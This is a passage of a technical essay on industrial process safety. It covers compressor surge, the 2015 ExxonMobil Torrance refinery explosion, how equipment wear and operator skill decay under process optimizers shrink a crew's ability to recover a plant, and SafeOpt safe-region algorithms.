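A centrifugal compressor throws gas outward with a spinning impeller and converts the gas's speed into pressure. At a fixed impeller speed, it produces more pressure as flow falls, up to a peak. If flow falls further, the compressor can no longer hold back the gas it has already compressed. Gas rushes backward, the outlet pressure drops, forward flow resumes, and the cycle repeats, often within seconds. This cycle, called surge, can ruin bearings and seals. To prevent it, an automatic anti-surge valve returns gas from the outlet to the inlet when flow gets too low.

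Surge limits one of the crew's most useful actions, which is turning the plant down. Cutting the feed often cuts the gas flow too, and the compressor may be close to its limit already. A made-up compressor curve shows how deposits and wear affect the distance:

H = 100 − 0.0125 · (q − 60)²

In this example, the compressor surges when flow falls below 60 percent of normal. If the process needs a pressure rise of 80 percent of the clean compressor's peak, the clean compressor delivers 100 percent of normal flow, which is 40 percentage points above surge. If dirty blades or worn internal seals lower the whole pressure curve by 10 percent, flow falls to 90 percent and the margin to 30 points. The margin shrinks faster as the curve drops further, to 22 points after a loss of 15 percent and zero after 20 percent.

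In practice a controller would speed up the compressor to restore the flow, until the motor or turbine reaches its maximum speed or power. The surge limit can also shift as the blades foul and erode, so an anti-surge controller tuned on a clean machine may open its valve too late. Washing removes many deposits, but repairing worn seals and eroded blades requires an overhaul.

No crew can react to surge within seconds, so crews rely on the automatic valve, but they may have to deal with a tripped compressor. In a hydrotreater, the circulating hydrogen carries heat out of the beds and limits coking. An engineer in an AFPM discussion described a unit that had shut down more than 60 times in six years because of its compressor. Each loss of circulation can reduce catalyst activity and raise the pressure drop through the reactor. Early in a run, the damage may go unnoticed because there is spare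 activity and spare space between the catalyst particles. A higher pressure drop pushes the compressor closer to surge, so even a disturbance that the crew handled well can leave less margin for the next one.

### Torrance: a valve nobody needed until the plant stopped

Some equipment matters only during a recovery, and wear in it can make the safe state the crew is trying to reach unavailable. This happened in an accident at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, in February 2015. No optimizer played a part. The fullest account is the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017).

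The explosion occurred in the fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into gasoline. Hot catalyst powder circulates between a reactor, where it meets the oil, and a regenerator, where air burns the coke off it. A slide valve between them controls the flow of used catalyst. The hydrocarbons on the reactor side of the valve must not mix with the air on the regenerator side. Gas leaving the regenerator drives a turbine called the expander, which helps power the air blower, and then passes through an electrostatic precipitator. The precipitator collects dust on charged plates, which spark in normal use.

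ExxonMobil's standby state for this unit was called Safe Park. The control system closed the slide valves, stopped the feed and the blower, and sent steam into the reactor. Hydrocarbons kept circulating through the main distillation column next to the reactor, and the precipitator stayed on. Two barriers were supposed to keep the hydrocarbons away from the air: a plug of catalyst that built up on the closed slide valve, and steam that kept the reactor at a higher pressure than the column.

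On February 11, the expander began to vibrate because catalyst had built up on its blades. Workers cleaned the blades the next day by injecting ground walnut shells, but the vibration returned three days later. A second cleaning on February 16 didn't help. At 12:50 that afternoon, the vibration reached its limit and the unit went into Safe Park automatically. Within minutes, catalyst was leaking through the closed slide valve.

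The valve had been in service since January 2009. In normal operation it stood partly open, and the abrasive powder passing through had worn away about 16 square inches of its internals. ExxonMobil's document on equipment degradation estimated the chance of such a failure for runs of four to five years between turnarounds, the planned shutdowns for maintenance. The company had scheduled the next turnaround for June 2015, after more than six years, and had not evaluated the risk of the longer run. It periodically tested the valve by partly closing it, which showed that the valve moved but not that it could seal. A review of damage mechanisms had listed erosion but recorded only a financial consequence, because the reviewers considered only normal operation.

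After four failed attempts to restart the expander, managers decided to open it. Workers couldn't isolate it the way the refinery's rules required. In 2012, after a similar failure, engineers had written a variance, an approved departure from those rules, and the job had gone well. One manager took the old variance to five others individually for approval. They held no formal meeting on whether it still applied, and nobody checked whether the unit was in the same condition as in 2012.

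The variance required at least 2,000 pounds of steam an hour, but no analysis supported that figure. An operator told CSB that he had asked whether the minimum should be much higher, and that his supervisor said the engineers had looked at it.

On the morning of February 18, steam leaking through the worn slide valve was escaping from a flange that workers had opened at the expander's outlet, so they couldn't safely finish the isolation. A manager's meeting notes from that morning include the question, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" The work continued, and to make the flange safe to approach, the shift supervisor had the steam to the riser, the pipe where oil normally meets catalyst, reduced from about 20,000 to about 7,500 pounds an hour by 7:16 a.m. With the catalyst plug gone, steam was the only barrier left against hydrocarbons in the column, and the reactor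 pressure was now too low to hold them back. They flowed through the reactor and the worn valve toward the precipitator.

At 8:07 a supervisor's personal monitor detected hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas present in the unit's hydrocarbons. At about 8:40 several more monitors went off, and operators began to evacuate the area. They raised the steam flow to 35,000 pounds an hour, but the hydrocarbons were already on the air side. The precipitator exploded at 8:48.

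The 2012 job had used slightly less steam. CSB compared the two occasions from the plant's own data:

| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for catalyst to fall below the lowest level sensor | 20 min | 9 min |
| Pressure from catalyst on the closed valve | about 5 psi | about 0 psi |
| Steam to the riser | about 7,000 lb/h | about 7,500 lb/h |
| Main column pressure | about 4 psig | 9–10 psig |

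The column pressure was higher because a second piece of neglected equipment, a fouled heat exchanger, was leaking. It had been due for cleaning and inspection in September 2013, but its isolation valve wouldn't close, and ExxonMobil decided to run it until the June 2015 turnaround. Its tubes developed holes and leaked light hydrocarbons into the column's hot oil, where they vaporized. The company had foreseen such a leak in its documents and again recorded only an economic consequence.

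The slide valve probably leaked in 2012 too, and industry experts told the CSB that even new valves may leak. But in 2012 enough catalyst stayed on the valve to form a plug, which the engineers confirmed by comparing pressure readings. In 2015 the same instruments would have shown that there was no plug, but management didn't check them. Managers relied on the 2012 job, which was good evidence about a valve with three years of wear, but by 2015 the valve had six years of wear.

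The crew also had little chance of noticing the backflow. The pressure sensors, as arranged, could not reliably show whether the column pressure exceeded the reactor pressure. The precipitator's gas analyzers measured carbon monoxide, because the company expected a hot regenerator to burn part of any hydrocarbons that got in, but in Safe Park the regenerator was too cool for that. The explosion came an hour and a half after the steam reduction, and for most of that time no one had a clear sign of trouble.

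Besides wear, CSB blames the lack of a procedure with limits for Safe Park, the reuse of the variance and the decision not to shut the unit down fully once the valve was known to leak. It also questions the use of this kind of control valve to seal off equipment. Managers preferred Safe Park partly because restarting from it was faster and partly because they thought a complete shutdown might be more hazardous. That concern can be reasonable, but they had not compared the risk of a shutdown with the risk of staying in Safe Park.

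Four contractors sought first aid for injuries from fleeing, although CSB's summary page, *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Explosion* (2017), lists two injured workers. A large piece of debris landed near tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California drivers an estimated $2.4 billion, according to CSB (2017).

### Repairs turn the boundary into a sawtooth

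Cleaning, regeneration and turnarounds widen the recoverable region, which then gradually narrows again, so a plot of its size over several years looks like a sawtooth. In the cooler example, the largest deviation the crew can recover shrinks from 4.4 K to 2.1 K in six months and returns to 4.4 K after a thorough cleaning. In real plants, the region doesn't return to the same size every time. Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues (2025) simulated repeated cleanings in *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data*, starting each run from a random heat transfer coefficient (U) between 9,500 and 10,500 W/m²K.

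A plant has many such sawtooth cycles, with different periods. A cooler may need cleaning twice a year, a catalyst lasts a few years, and a valve inside the main process can be repaired only during a turnaround. Because a turnaround resets so many of these cycles at once, they tend to reach their low points together in the months before the next one. At Torrance, both the slide valve and the leaking exchanger were due for maintenance in the June 2015 turnaround. Postponing a turnaround prolongs all these low points, which is why the CSB wants refineries to evaluate the risk first.

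### Compensation hides the loss until it runs out

An operator watching the main temperatures may not notice the slow loss, because the controller compensates for it, as Bainbridge warned. In a fouling exchanger, the controller makes the heating stream hotter, as Anantharaman and colleagues point out, so the loss shows up in that stream's temperature. For the cooler, the fourth column of the table shows the loss as a rise in the share of cooling capacity that normal operation uses, from 67 percent at first to 81 percent after six months.

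Software can at least sometimes detect this hidden degradation. Anantharaman and colleagues estimated the declining U from simulated data of a plant under control, using a neural network combined with the known heat-balance equations. They needed to know the flows and the exchanger's dimensions. They proved that the estimate is possible with the simplest type of controller but did not examine other types.

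An optimizer makes fouling harder to detect because it can compensate in more ways than a single control loop can. When one cooler fouls, the optimizer can send more of the load to another, close a bypass, lower the feed temperature and reduce the feed rate slightly. Each change is small, so no single valve position looks unusual. The product stays on specification, and the energy bill rises only a little.

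Many of these moves are the same ones the crew would need in an emergency. If the optimizer has gradually opened a cooling valve from 60 to 95 percent to keep production up, an operator who takes over after a trip can open it only another 5 percent. The optimizer holds the temperature steady as long as it has a move left. Once the last valve is fully open, the temperature starts to drift at a rate that depends on how fast the plant is degrading, and by then the plant may have been outside the recoverable region for weeks.

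### When the plant cannot stay where it was

A cautious engineer might keep the optimizer at operating points from which the crew has already recovered the plant. This is possible with a fouling cooler until the region shrinks so far that it excludes those points, but an aging catalyst soon makes it impractical. At 360 °C with half the original activity, the reactor in the earlier example could treat only about half as much feed to the same sulfur content (if the reaction is first-order, meaning that its rate is proportional to the amount of sulfur left). The owners can accept that loss, sell diesel with more sulfur, replace the catalyst early or run hotter. Most will run hotter, and the crew's recoveries in the first year will then have been at a temperature the unit no longer uses.

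Unlike an overnight jump by an optimizer, this kind of move is one people can see coming. If a reactor's temperature has been rising by 1 °C a month, its engineers know that it will probably be at least 12 °C hotter in a year. They can work out how much time the crew will have to recover the plant at that temperature, and let each shift practice on a simulator before the reactor gets there.

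## What crews learn, forget and lose through turnover

Engineers can calculate how much cooling a fouled exchanger has left, but it is much harder to find out how long the crew on shift would need to recover the plant, which matters just as much. In the earlier example of the self-heating reactor, the largest deviation a crew can recover is dmax · exp(−required time/τ). With τ at 10 minutes, each extra minute of required time makes that deviation about 10 percent smaller. With a clean cooler, a crew that has slowed from 10 minutes to 13 can recover the reactor from a deviation of at most 3.3 K, down from 4.4 K. After four months of fouling, the same crew's limit is 2.0 K.

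Crews get faster as they learn and slower as they forget, and their members change through turnover. Operators may learn from an optimizer's moves, but they get less practice of their own while it runs, and newcomers may never see the plant run without it. These processes call for different remedies. An operator who has forgotten a recovery needs a refresher, while a newcomer needs to be taught it for the first time.

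### Does watching teach people to take over?

Staff at Yokkaichi believed that people gained know-how by watching the software move the valves. Kessel and Wickens tested that kind of belief in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982). Eighteen people either controlled a moving display or monitored it, and had to notice when its behavior changed. Those in control noticed sooner and more accurately. Practice in controlling also made people better at monitoring later, but practice in monitoring didn't carry over to controlling.

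Kessel and Wickens had described an experiment of this design in an earlier conference paper, *The Internal Model*. A target wandered across a screen, and a student either kept a cursor on it with a hand control or watched a simulated autopilot do so. From time to time the cursor began to respond differently, which made it harder to keep steady. The student then had six seconds to press a trigger before the system started returning to normal. One group controlled the cursor for three days and then watched for three. A second group did the reverse, and a third watched on all six days.

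When the former controllers switched to watching, they detected the changes better than people who were watching for the first time. The group that only watched got no benefit in its second three days from the first three. Students who had watched before taking control started out ahead of complete beginners, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable and was gone by the second day of testing.

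If operators behave similarly, the crew that ran a plant by hand before the optimizer arrived will supervise it well for some time because of their manual experience. People hired later will learn much less from the same hours in the same control room. Bainbridge expected this too. A successful takeover in the optimizer's first year is therefore weak evidence of what the crew could do ten years later.

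The experiment measured only whether people noticed a change, which is the first part of a recovery, and it measured this in seconds with a cursor. Kessel and Wickens attributed the controllers' advantage largely to what they felt through the hand control. If they are right, the result might not apply to control rooms at all, because a console operator feels nothing of the kind when typing in a new valve position. However, Gawron's 2019 review of this research, *Is Something Wrong?*, reports that Kessel and Wickens also tried a joystick with no resistance, and it didn't make people worse at detecting failures. This weakens the objection but leaves the advantage unexplained.

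Other experiments found the opposite effect of being in control. Gawron describes a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulator in zero visibility. They took longer to detect a failure in a direction they were steering by hand, and those were the only failures they missed. Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling helps when it provides useful cues and leaves enough attention to use them, and otherwise just adds work. This seems right, and it means that an operator busy running a large unit by hand may notice a new fault later than one watching software run it. But Ephrath and Curry's pilots all knew how to fly by hand, so their result concerns what people should be doing when a failure occurs, not how they acquire the skill to deal with it, which is what the transfer experiment tested.

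Operators who only watch the software may also miss more of its errors as it improves. In work by Parasuraman and colleagues that Gawron summarizes, people who ran a simulated engine task by hand detected 70 percent of its malfunctions, while those who monitored it under automatic control detected fewer than 40 percent. Pilots did better, but still caught fewer than 60 percent. In another experiment, people caught fewer of the automation's failures when it was more reliable. Operators may therefore check an optimizer less closely if it errs twice a year than if it errs every week.

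### Watching a state being held is not practice in leaving it

Suppose the optimizer keeps the self-heating reactor within half a degree of its setpoint by moving the cooling valve a few percent at a time. After a month, an attentive operator knows the normal valve position and how the temperature responds to small changes. The operator may also have learned that the plant runs well at a feed rate the crew used to avoid.

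A recovery requires different moves. In the earlier example, the crew opens the cooling valve fully and then has to close it again once the deviation is gone. If the operator closes it two minutes too late, the reactor ends up 2.7 K below its setpoint. Like a reactor that is too hot, one that is too cold moves further from the setpoint in this simplified model, because its reaction slows and gives off less heat. The operator then also has to keep the reaction from dying out.

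The operator never saw the valve fully open during the month of steady running, and so had no chance to learn when to close it from that position. The historian has no data on this either, and watching more steady running wouldn't help. An optimizer's model has the same gap when its inputs have never varied, but an engineer can retrain the model in an afternoon on data from elsewhere.

Operators also cannot copy some of the optimizer's moves, such as correcting two valves together every few minutes. To take over, they need a cruder method, such as fixing one valve in a safe position and controlling the column with the other. The optimizer never uses that method, so operators cannot learn it by watching it run.

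### What would let a crew learn from the optimizer

People learn more from automation that makes them do part of the work. Gawron reports an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults in a ship's systems with one of two kinds of support. One kind diagnosed the fault automatically, while the other gave the same advice only after the student had entered values from the subsystems that were behaving abnormally. Students with the fully automatic version took more incorrect actions. When the students later worked without support, those who had entered the values themselves tackled problems in a more structured way.

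*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a consistent result from a controlled experiment with logic puzzles and a simulated AI assistant. When help cost less, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse after the assistant was gone. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may simply have asked more. The paper interprets the results to mean that how much people keep thinking independently matters more than AI use itself. It suggests interfaces that prompt users for a first attempt, delay help or give only a hint.

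*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for a signature in their practice records that might reveal how they used AI. Users with a stronger signature improved more slowly, except for those who also appeared on the rosters of two major programming competitions. One explanation is that some people use AI to practice more effectively, while others use it to avoid practicing and tend not to qualify for serious competitions. The evidence is observational, so there may be other explanations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes controlled experiments, which show that assistance can improve immediate performance while unassisted ability stays flat or falls, with large differences depending on how the interaction is designed.

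That paper also points out that the data companies collect on AI use record what people produce with it, not what they are learning. Similarly, after an optimizer goes in, a plant's historian will show lower steam consumption and fewer manual interventions whether the operators are gaining or losing skill.

These results come from puzzles and programming, which are very different from running a distillation column, but they suggest how a plant might set up an optimizer so that operators learn from it. Once or twice a shift, the display could hide the optimizer's next move and ask the operator to choose one. It would then show what the optimizer did, which limit it was trying to avoid and what happened to the plant over the next half hour. Operators could also replay a difficult afternoon from the historian on a simulator, with the optimizer switched off partway through. The replay matters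 more for recovery because it gives them practice in getting the plant out of a difficult state. An optimizer that only recommends moves, like Evonik's, can also teach operators, but only if they think before accepting, because approving every recommendation amounts to watching.

Current displays don't encourage this kind of learning. Dave Strobhar, who founded the Center for Operator Performance, considers APC graphics very poor because they were designed for engineers instead of operators. In 2023 he said the center intended to test better graphics as one of several remedies.

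### The Lamar University study

Strobhar was discussing a study that directly measured forgetting under APC. His center is a consortium of operating companies and vendors created in 2007, according to Emerson, an automation supplier. The industry had suspected for a decade or more that APC erodes operators' skills. Some companies were already switching it off for a week at a time to keep crews in practice, without data on whether they needed to. The center therefore commissioned James Henry of Lamar University in Texas to measure the effect.

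The public account of the results is an interview with Strobhar in Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023). Henry trained engineering students for about three weeks to run a simulated debutanizer, a distillation column that separates butane and lighter components from gasoline. Once they had reached a level they could sustain, he split them into groups that would run the column with APC on and off for different lengths of time. After one week with APC on, the students had lost about 10 percent of their skill. After two weeks without having to intervene, their accuracy had dropped from about 60 percent to about 30 percent. Students who spent three to six weeks under APC did no worse.

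These figures are striking, but they are weak evidence. In the interview, Strobhar didn't mention how many students took part, how Henry scored accuracy or how much the students differed from one another. The pattern is also a little odd. Forgetting curves usually fall fastest at the start, but this one falls slightly in the first week, steeply in the second and not at all afterward. If each group had only a few students, chance could produce this shape. Strobhar also didn't mention a comparison group that stayed away from the column, so we can't tell whether watching APC did any harm or whether the students would have forgotten just as much without it.

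The students also had only three weeks of experience, while many console operators have years. Strobhar expected operators' numbers to differ but follow a similar pattern, because he had seen that when the center tested both groups on other tasks. Earlier research gives some reason to think operators' numbers would be much better. A review of skill retention by MITRE (2021) cites one study that found retention depends on initial proficiency, and another, with 126 students, that found enough original training can outweigh the benefit of later rehearsal. A veteran who has run a column by hand for 15 years has had a great deal of original training, while an operator hired after the APC went in may have had no more than Henry's students.

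A student with no training might have scored close to 30 percent, so the plateau may mean that the trained students had lost all the skill they gained, rather than that crews keep part of their skill indefinitely.

### A slower rate from a larger body of evidence

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, that combines 1,344 results from 457 reports, though little of this evidence concerns process plants. It compares how well people performed at the end of training with how they performed after a period without using the skill. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

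These numbers imply that the whole gain in accuracy was about 1.0 standard deviations, since 6.5 months at 0.08 is 0.52, or half of it. The same calculation gives about 1.6 for speed. On the fitted straight line, an average person who hasn't practiced for a year has lost 92 percent of the gain in accuracy but only 46 percent of the gain in speed. The two figures come from different tasks and studies, and people can trade accuracy for speed, so this is only a rough guide. But if it applies to operators at all, those who are out of practice would still act quickly and make many more mistakes. In a plant, the time to spot and undo a wrong move counts toward the required time, and some moves can't be undone.

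The rate is much slower than at Lamar, where students lost half of their accuracy in two weeks. Running a column may be harder to remember than the average task in the meta-analysis, which lists task type and complexity among the possible influences on the rate of decay. Much of the literature concerns soldiers and medical staff. The definition of a skill also matters. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the meta-analysis, included only tasks with a physical output and excluded tests of whether people could recite or recognize a procedure. Turning field valves in the right order would fit that definition. But the hardest part of many recoveries is working out what has failed, and the meta-analysis doesn't show how quickly people forget how to do that.

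A plant that needs a number for its own crew would have to measure it.

### What keeps a start-up procedure fresh

Starting up a plant resembles a recovery in one respect, which is that people do it rarely and have to get it right. Researchers have therefore used simulated start-ups to compare ways of keeping a skill alive. *Counteracting skill decay* (2014) reports two experiments with 68 participants each. Each experiment compared two kinds of refresher:

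| Refresher | What the person does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Repeats the start-up | Kept the skill |
| Skill demonstration | Shows that they can perform the start-up | Kept the skill, at a higher mental workload |
| Symbolic rehearsal | Goes through the steps mentally or on paper | Kept the knowledge, but the skill declined moderately |
| Procedural knowledge test | Answers questions about the procedure | Kept the knowledge, but the skill declined moderately |

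Operators can remember what to do and still get worse at doing it. If a plant checks its crew's readiness with an annual written test, operators could score well even though they can no longer recover the plant in time.

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, made the comparison with more people and three versions of the task. In each version, 80 engineering students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated wastewater plant. In the simplest, they had to complete 13 steps in the right order within three minutes while checking a tank level every 50 seconds. In another, the last steps depended on the temperature of a heater, and in the hardest, the students had to run two sequences at once. A week later, three groups had a refresher of about half an hour and a fourth had none. After another week, everyone had to start up the plant without help.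 The refreshers reduced mistakes in all three versions, and practice reduced them the most.

Two weeks is a short time. A start-up also comes with written steps, whereas after a trip operators first have to work out which steps apply. The version that depended on the heater temperature came closest to requiring this, but the students knew in advance which conditions to look for.

Frank and Kluge explain forgetting as difficulty retrieving a skill that remains in memory, caused by competing material. If that is right, someone who once knew a recovery well should regain it faster than a beginner could learn it. Their schedule allowed two hours for learning and half an hour for refreshing, but they chose those times and did not measure how long each took.

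Refreshers have shown promise in the chemical industry as well. In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) used a virtual-reality simulation to refresh the emergency skills of 24 trainee chemical technicians, who then made fewer errors and responded faster. They also tried short on-the-job teamwork exercises with 45 people. They note that aviation and shipping have well-established refresher training, while the chemical industry has no comparable standard. The Flight Safety Foundation describes how airline pilots also occasionally switch off automated systems to practice flying by hand.

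According to Ruhr University Bochum (2022), a video can restore a skill that an employee already has, while less experienced employees benefit more from practical exercises. This agrees with Kessel and Wickens, in whose study the participants who monitored well were former controllers. The same refresher can therefore work for operators who have performed the recovery before but do little for the rest of the crew.

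### When the people who practiced leave

Suppose every console operator at a plant practices a certain recovery this year and nobody practices it again. Each year, 12 percent of the operators leave, and people who have never practiced the recovery replace them. The 12 percent is an assumption for the sake of the example. After t years, the share of operators who have practiced is

s(t) = 0.88ᵗ

After five years, 53 percent of console operators have the practice, so a randomly chosen operator has a 47 percent chance of lacking it. The last column of the table assumes that two operators are on duty and that the plant assigns them to shifts at random.

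| Years since the practice | Operators who practiced | Chance that a given operator never did | Chance that neither of two operators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 32% | 10% |
| 5 | 53% | 47% | 22% |
| 10 | 28% | 72% | 52% |

Recovery evidence goes out of date faster than the table suggests, because it applies to a particular crew. Suppose a crew of six brought the plant back by hand. If each member has an 88 percent chance of staying each year, the chance that all six still work there a year later is 0.88⁶, or 46 percent. After five years it is 2 percent. The remaining members may be able to recover the plant without the others, but the earlier recovery isn't evidence that they can.

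Averaging over the operators would be a mistake, because the required recovery time has to be one that any crew can meet. Suppose operators who have practiced need 10 minutes to recover the reactor and the others need 17. After five years, the average is 13.3 minutes, which corresponds to a largest recoverable deviation of 3.2 K, but no crew at the plant has that limit. The limit is 4.4 K when a practiced crew is on shift and 2.2 K when an unpracticed one is. The optimizer has no information about who is on shift, so the figure to use is 2.2 K.

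Real departures aren't random. If most of the people who leave are recent hires who didn't like shift work, the experienced operators stay and the 53 percent is too low. If most are retiring, the 53 percent is too high, and the plant also loses the people who have handled the most upsets. In *Combating Worldwide Effects of Automation on Workforce Competency*, Burress, Grigoleit and Silva of Chevron list rising retirements and an inexperienced workforce among the problems that companies try to solve with more automation. They say automation is known to contribute to skill degradation.

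Not all of the 53 percent can still perform the recovery, because they haven't practiced it for five years either. The table counts people who once had the skill, whether or not they have since forgotten it. By the meta-analysis's straight-line estimate of forgetting, an average person would have lost the whole gain in accuracy after about 13 months.

How newcomers learn the job also affects whether a crew can recover the plant. *The Capability-Demand Gap In US Refining and Petrochemical Console Operations* describes many sites with no formal curriculum, where a new console operator shadows an experienced one for weeks or months until able to repeat the trainer's main tasks. It calls this training by osmosis. The method works acceptably when the trainer is running the plant. Under an optimizer, though, the trainer's main tasks are supervising the software and acknowledging alarms, and the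 newcomer can learn to repeat them perfectly without ever recovering the plant.

### Organizational forgetting

Economists have studied a similar loss in manufacturing, which they call organizational forgetting. Factories usually need fewer hours of labor per unit as they gain experience. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly, so a factory's total past output overstates its current knowledge. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) found strong support for organizational forgetting in aircraft production.

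A common way to describe this is to let experience decay while new production adds to it:

K(t) = λ · K(t−1) + q(t)

where K is the stock of experience, q is the new experience gained in a year and λ is the fraction that survives from one year to the next. The studies concern labor productivity and not emergencies, so their estimates of λ don't apply to a control room. The equation can still show what happens when an optimizer prevents upsets.

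Let K count the recoveries that the present operators have performed by hand, and let turnover at 12 percent a year be the only loss, so that λ is 0.88. In a plant with four recoveries a year, each by one operator, K settles at 4/0.12, or about 33. If an optimizer then reduces recoveries to one a year, K will eventually fall to about 8, but it takes five and a half years to get halfway there. In the meantime the plant has fewer upsets and a crew that still handles them well, so the optimizer looks like an unqualified success. The loss of experience shows up years later, when few people will connect it with the optimizer.

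### Can the software stand in for the missing expertise?

One could object that the plant needs less expertise once the software is running. Strobhar himself says that APC acts like an experienced operator all the time, whatever the skill of the person at the console, and calls it a potential cure for skills lost through retirement. In Automation World's *Improving Human Effectiveness*, he said an early project of his center supported a refinery's suspicion that advanced control could lower the expertise needed.

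This is a good argument about total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that before the optimizer a crew had to recover the plant four times a year and failed 2 percent of the time, or 0.08 failures a year. With the optimizer, it has to do so once a year and fails 6 percent of the time, or 0.06 failures a year. The crew is three times as likely to fail when it takes over, but the plant is safer because the crew takes over less often. Anyone who objects to an optimizer only because it erodes skill needs to account for cases like this.

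The comparison assumes that the remaining recovery is as difficult as the four were. It may well be harder, because the software handles mild disturbances but shuts off during severe ones, or trips because of a failed sensor that also misleads the crew. The argument also doesn't show that the recoverable region is any larger, because the software can't help the crew once it has tripped. Strobhar makes the same qualification, that new operators at a plant relying solely on APC will fall short when it shuts off. He quotes an operator as saying that "APC makes good operators better and bad operators worse."

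Some batch plants have accepted this and no longer expect anyone to run the process by hand. If the automation fails, they stop, so the crew needs to be able to reach only one safe end state. Strobhar doubts that large continuous plants can do the same.

The other reply is that a plant can train its new staff, which makes the turnover example too pessimistic. Suppose the plant trains half of the operators who lack the practice each year, before that year's departures. The share who have practiced then settles at 79 percent instead of falling toward zero. A wave of retirements could even enlarge the recoverable region if the plant includes recoveries in its initial training, because a newcomer who practiced the recovery on a simulator last month may be faster than a veteran who last performed it five years ago.

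Chemical Processing's *Build Operator Expertise Faster* warns that knowledge may not improve people's performance unless they acquired it through real or simulated experience. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) note that training can aim at quick learning or at retention through periods without practice. Retention matters more for a recovery that operators may not need for years, so a test on the last day of the course is a poor measure of success. Practice doesn't always require an expensive simulator. According to Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator*, the Center for Operator Performance and Klein Associates found that plants could easily adapt the military's decision-making exercises, with sessions as short as an occasional hour at the start of a shift.

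Automation World describes an operator who, on the simulator, treated ambiguous data as a sign of a leak, but said she wouldn't be sure what to do with such data at the real console. Strobhar concluded that simulators are good for training people to shut a process down but support some other decisions less well. A crew that has learned its recoveries on a simulator may therefore be able to shut the plant down from nearly as many states as the veterans could, but keep it running from fewer.

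## Safe-region algorithms that only grow, and one that can shrink

Fouling, forgetting and turnover all move the boundary of the recoverable region, so software meant to keep an optimizer inside it has to allow for that movement. BCOOLER rejected actions that its networks predicted to be risky, but it had no proof that the remaining ones were safe. Control researchers have developed algorithms with such a proof. Most are designed for a fixed boundary, and their safe region can only grow. One exception, tried on simulated gas compressors, can also shrink its safe region.

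In this research, a setting is "safe" if it keeps certain measured quantities within limits while the software is running. A crew needs more than that to recover a plant, but how long old evidence remains valid matters in both cases.

### SafeOpt grows outward from a known safe setting

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for a machine's best setting while trying only settings that it can show to be safe. The original version defined safety as a minimum level of performance. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended SafeOpt to several separate limits.

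SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that engineers already know is safe, then fits a Gaussian process to the measurements. For every setting, tried or untried, this model gives a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is small near settings the machine has tried and grows with distance. How fast it grows depends on the kernel, a formula for how closely the results at two settings should agree. The true value should lie between μ − √β·σ and μ + √β·σ, and a larger β makes this more certain.

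Let c(x) be the margin to a limit at setting x, so that a negative value is a violation, and let l(x) be the lower end of its interval. SafeOpt admits a new setting x′ if some setting x in the safe set satisfies

l(x) − Lx · |x − x′| ≥ 0

where Lx is the fastest rate at which the margin can change from one setting to the next. If there are several limits, x′ has to pass this test for each of them.

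Suppose a reactor must keep a minimum reserve of cooling, and c is the reserve beyond that minimum (all the numbers are invented). At 180 °C the interval for c runs from 0.20 to 0.24 MW, and c can't change by more than 0.02 MW per degree. In the worst case c reaches zero at 190 °C, so SafeOpt counts everything up to that temperature as safe. It then tries 186 °C and finds that c is between 0.15 and 0.19 MW. In the worst case c now reaches zero at 193.5 °C, so the safe set has grown by 3.5 degrees.

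SafeOpt next tries the setting with the most uncertain outcome among those that could be the best or could enlarge the safe set. Early on, these usually lie at the edge of the set. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the algorithm never breaks a limit and eventually comes close to the best setting it can reach through safe steps. It may miss a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe gap. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) points out that a poor starting set combined with cautious tuning can also keep the search from making progress.

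In one experiment, SafeOpt tuned two parameters of a small quadrotor's position controller, starting from values that made the quadrotor fly poorly. In 30 flights, SafeOpt found much better values and never tried any that fell below the required performance.

### Why the safe set never shrinks

After each trial the Gaussian process produces a new interval, Q, for every setting. SafeOpt doesn't simply replace the old interval with it. It keeps only the overlap:

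C(new) = C(old) ∩ Q

The lower end of C can therefore rise but never fall, and a setting that has passed the test once will always pass it. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) explains that SafeOpt needs a safe set that does not shrink, and that the overlap ensures this even if the uncertainty later increases.

Intersecting the intervals is sound for a fixed function, because a true margin that lies in both intervals must lie in their overlap. But c is modeled as depending on the setting and not on time, so after the cooler fouls, the old interval still limits the estimate as much as a new one, even though it describes the cooler before it fouled. The Gaussian process also leaves out time. If engineers measure the margin at 180 °C twice, a year apart, it treats the results as two noisy readings of one number and averages them.

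Berkenkamp and colleagues also offer a more practical version, which they used for the quadrotor. It relies on the current error bars alone:

S = S0 ∪ { x : l(x) ≥ 0 for every limit }

where S0 is the starting set. A setting can now drop out if new data lower its bound, unless it belongs to S0. In a plant, S0 would probably consist of the states that engineers tested at commissioning, when the cooler was clean and the crew had just finished training. The algorithm would thus give permanent protection to its oldest evidence.

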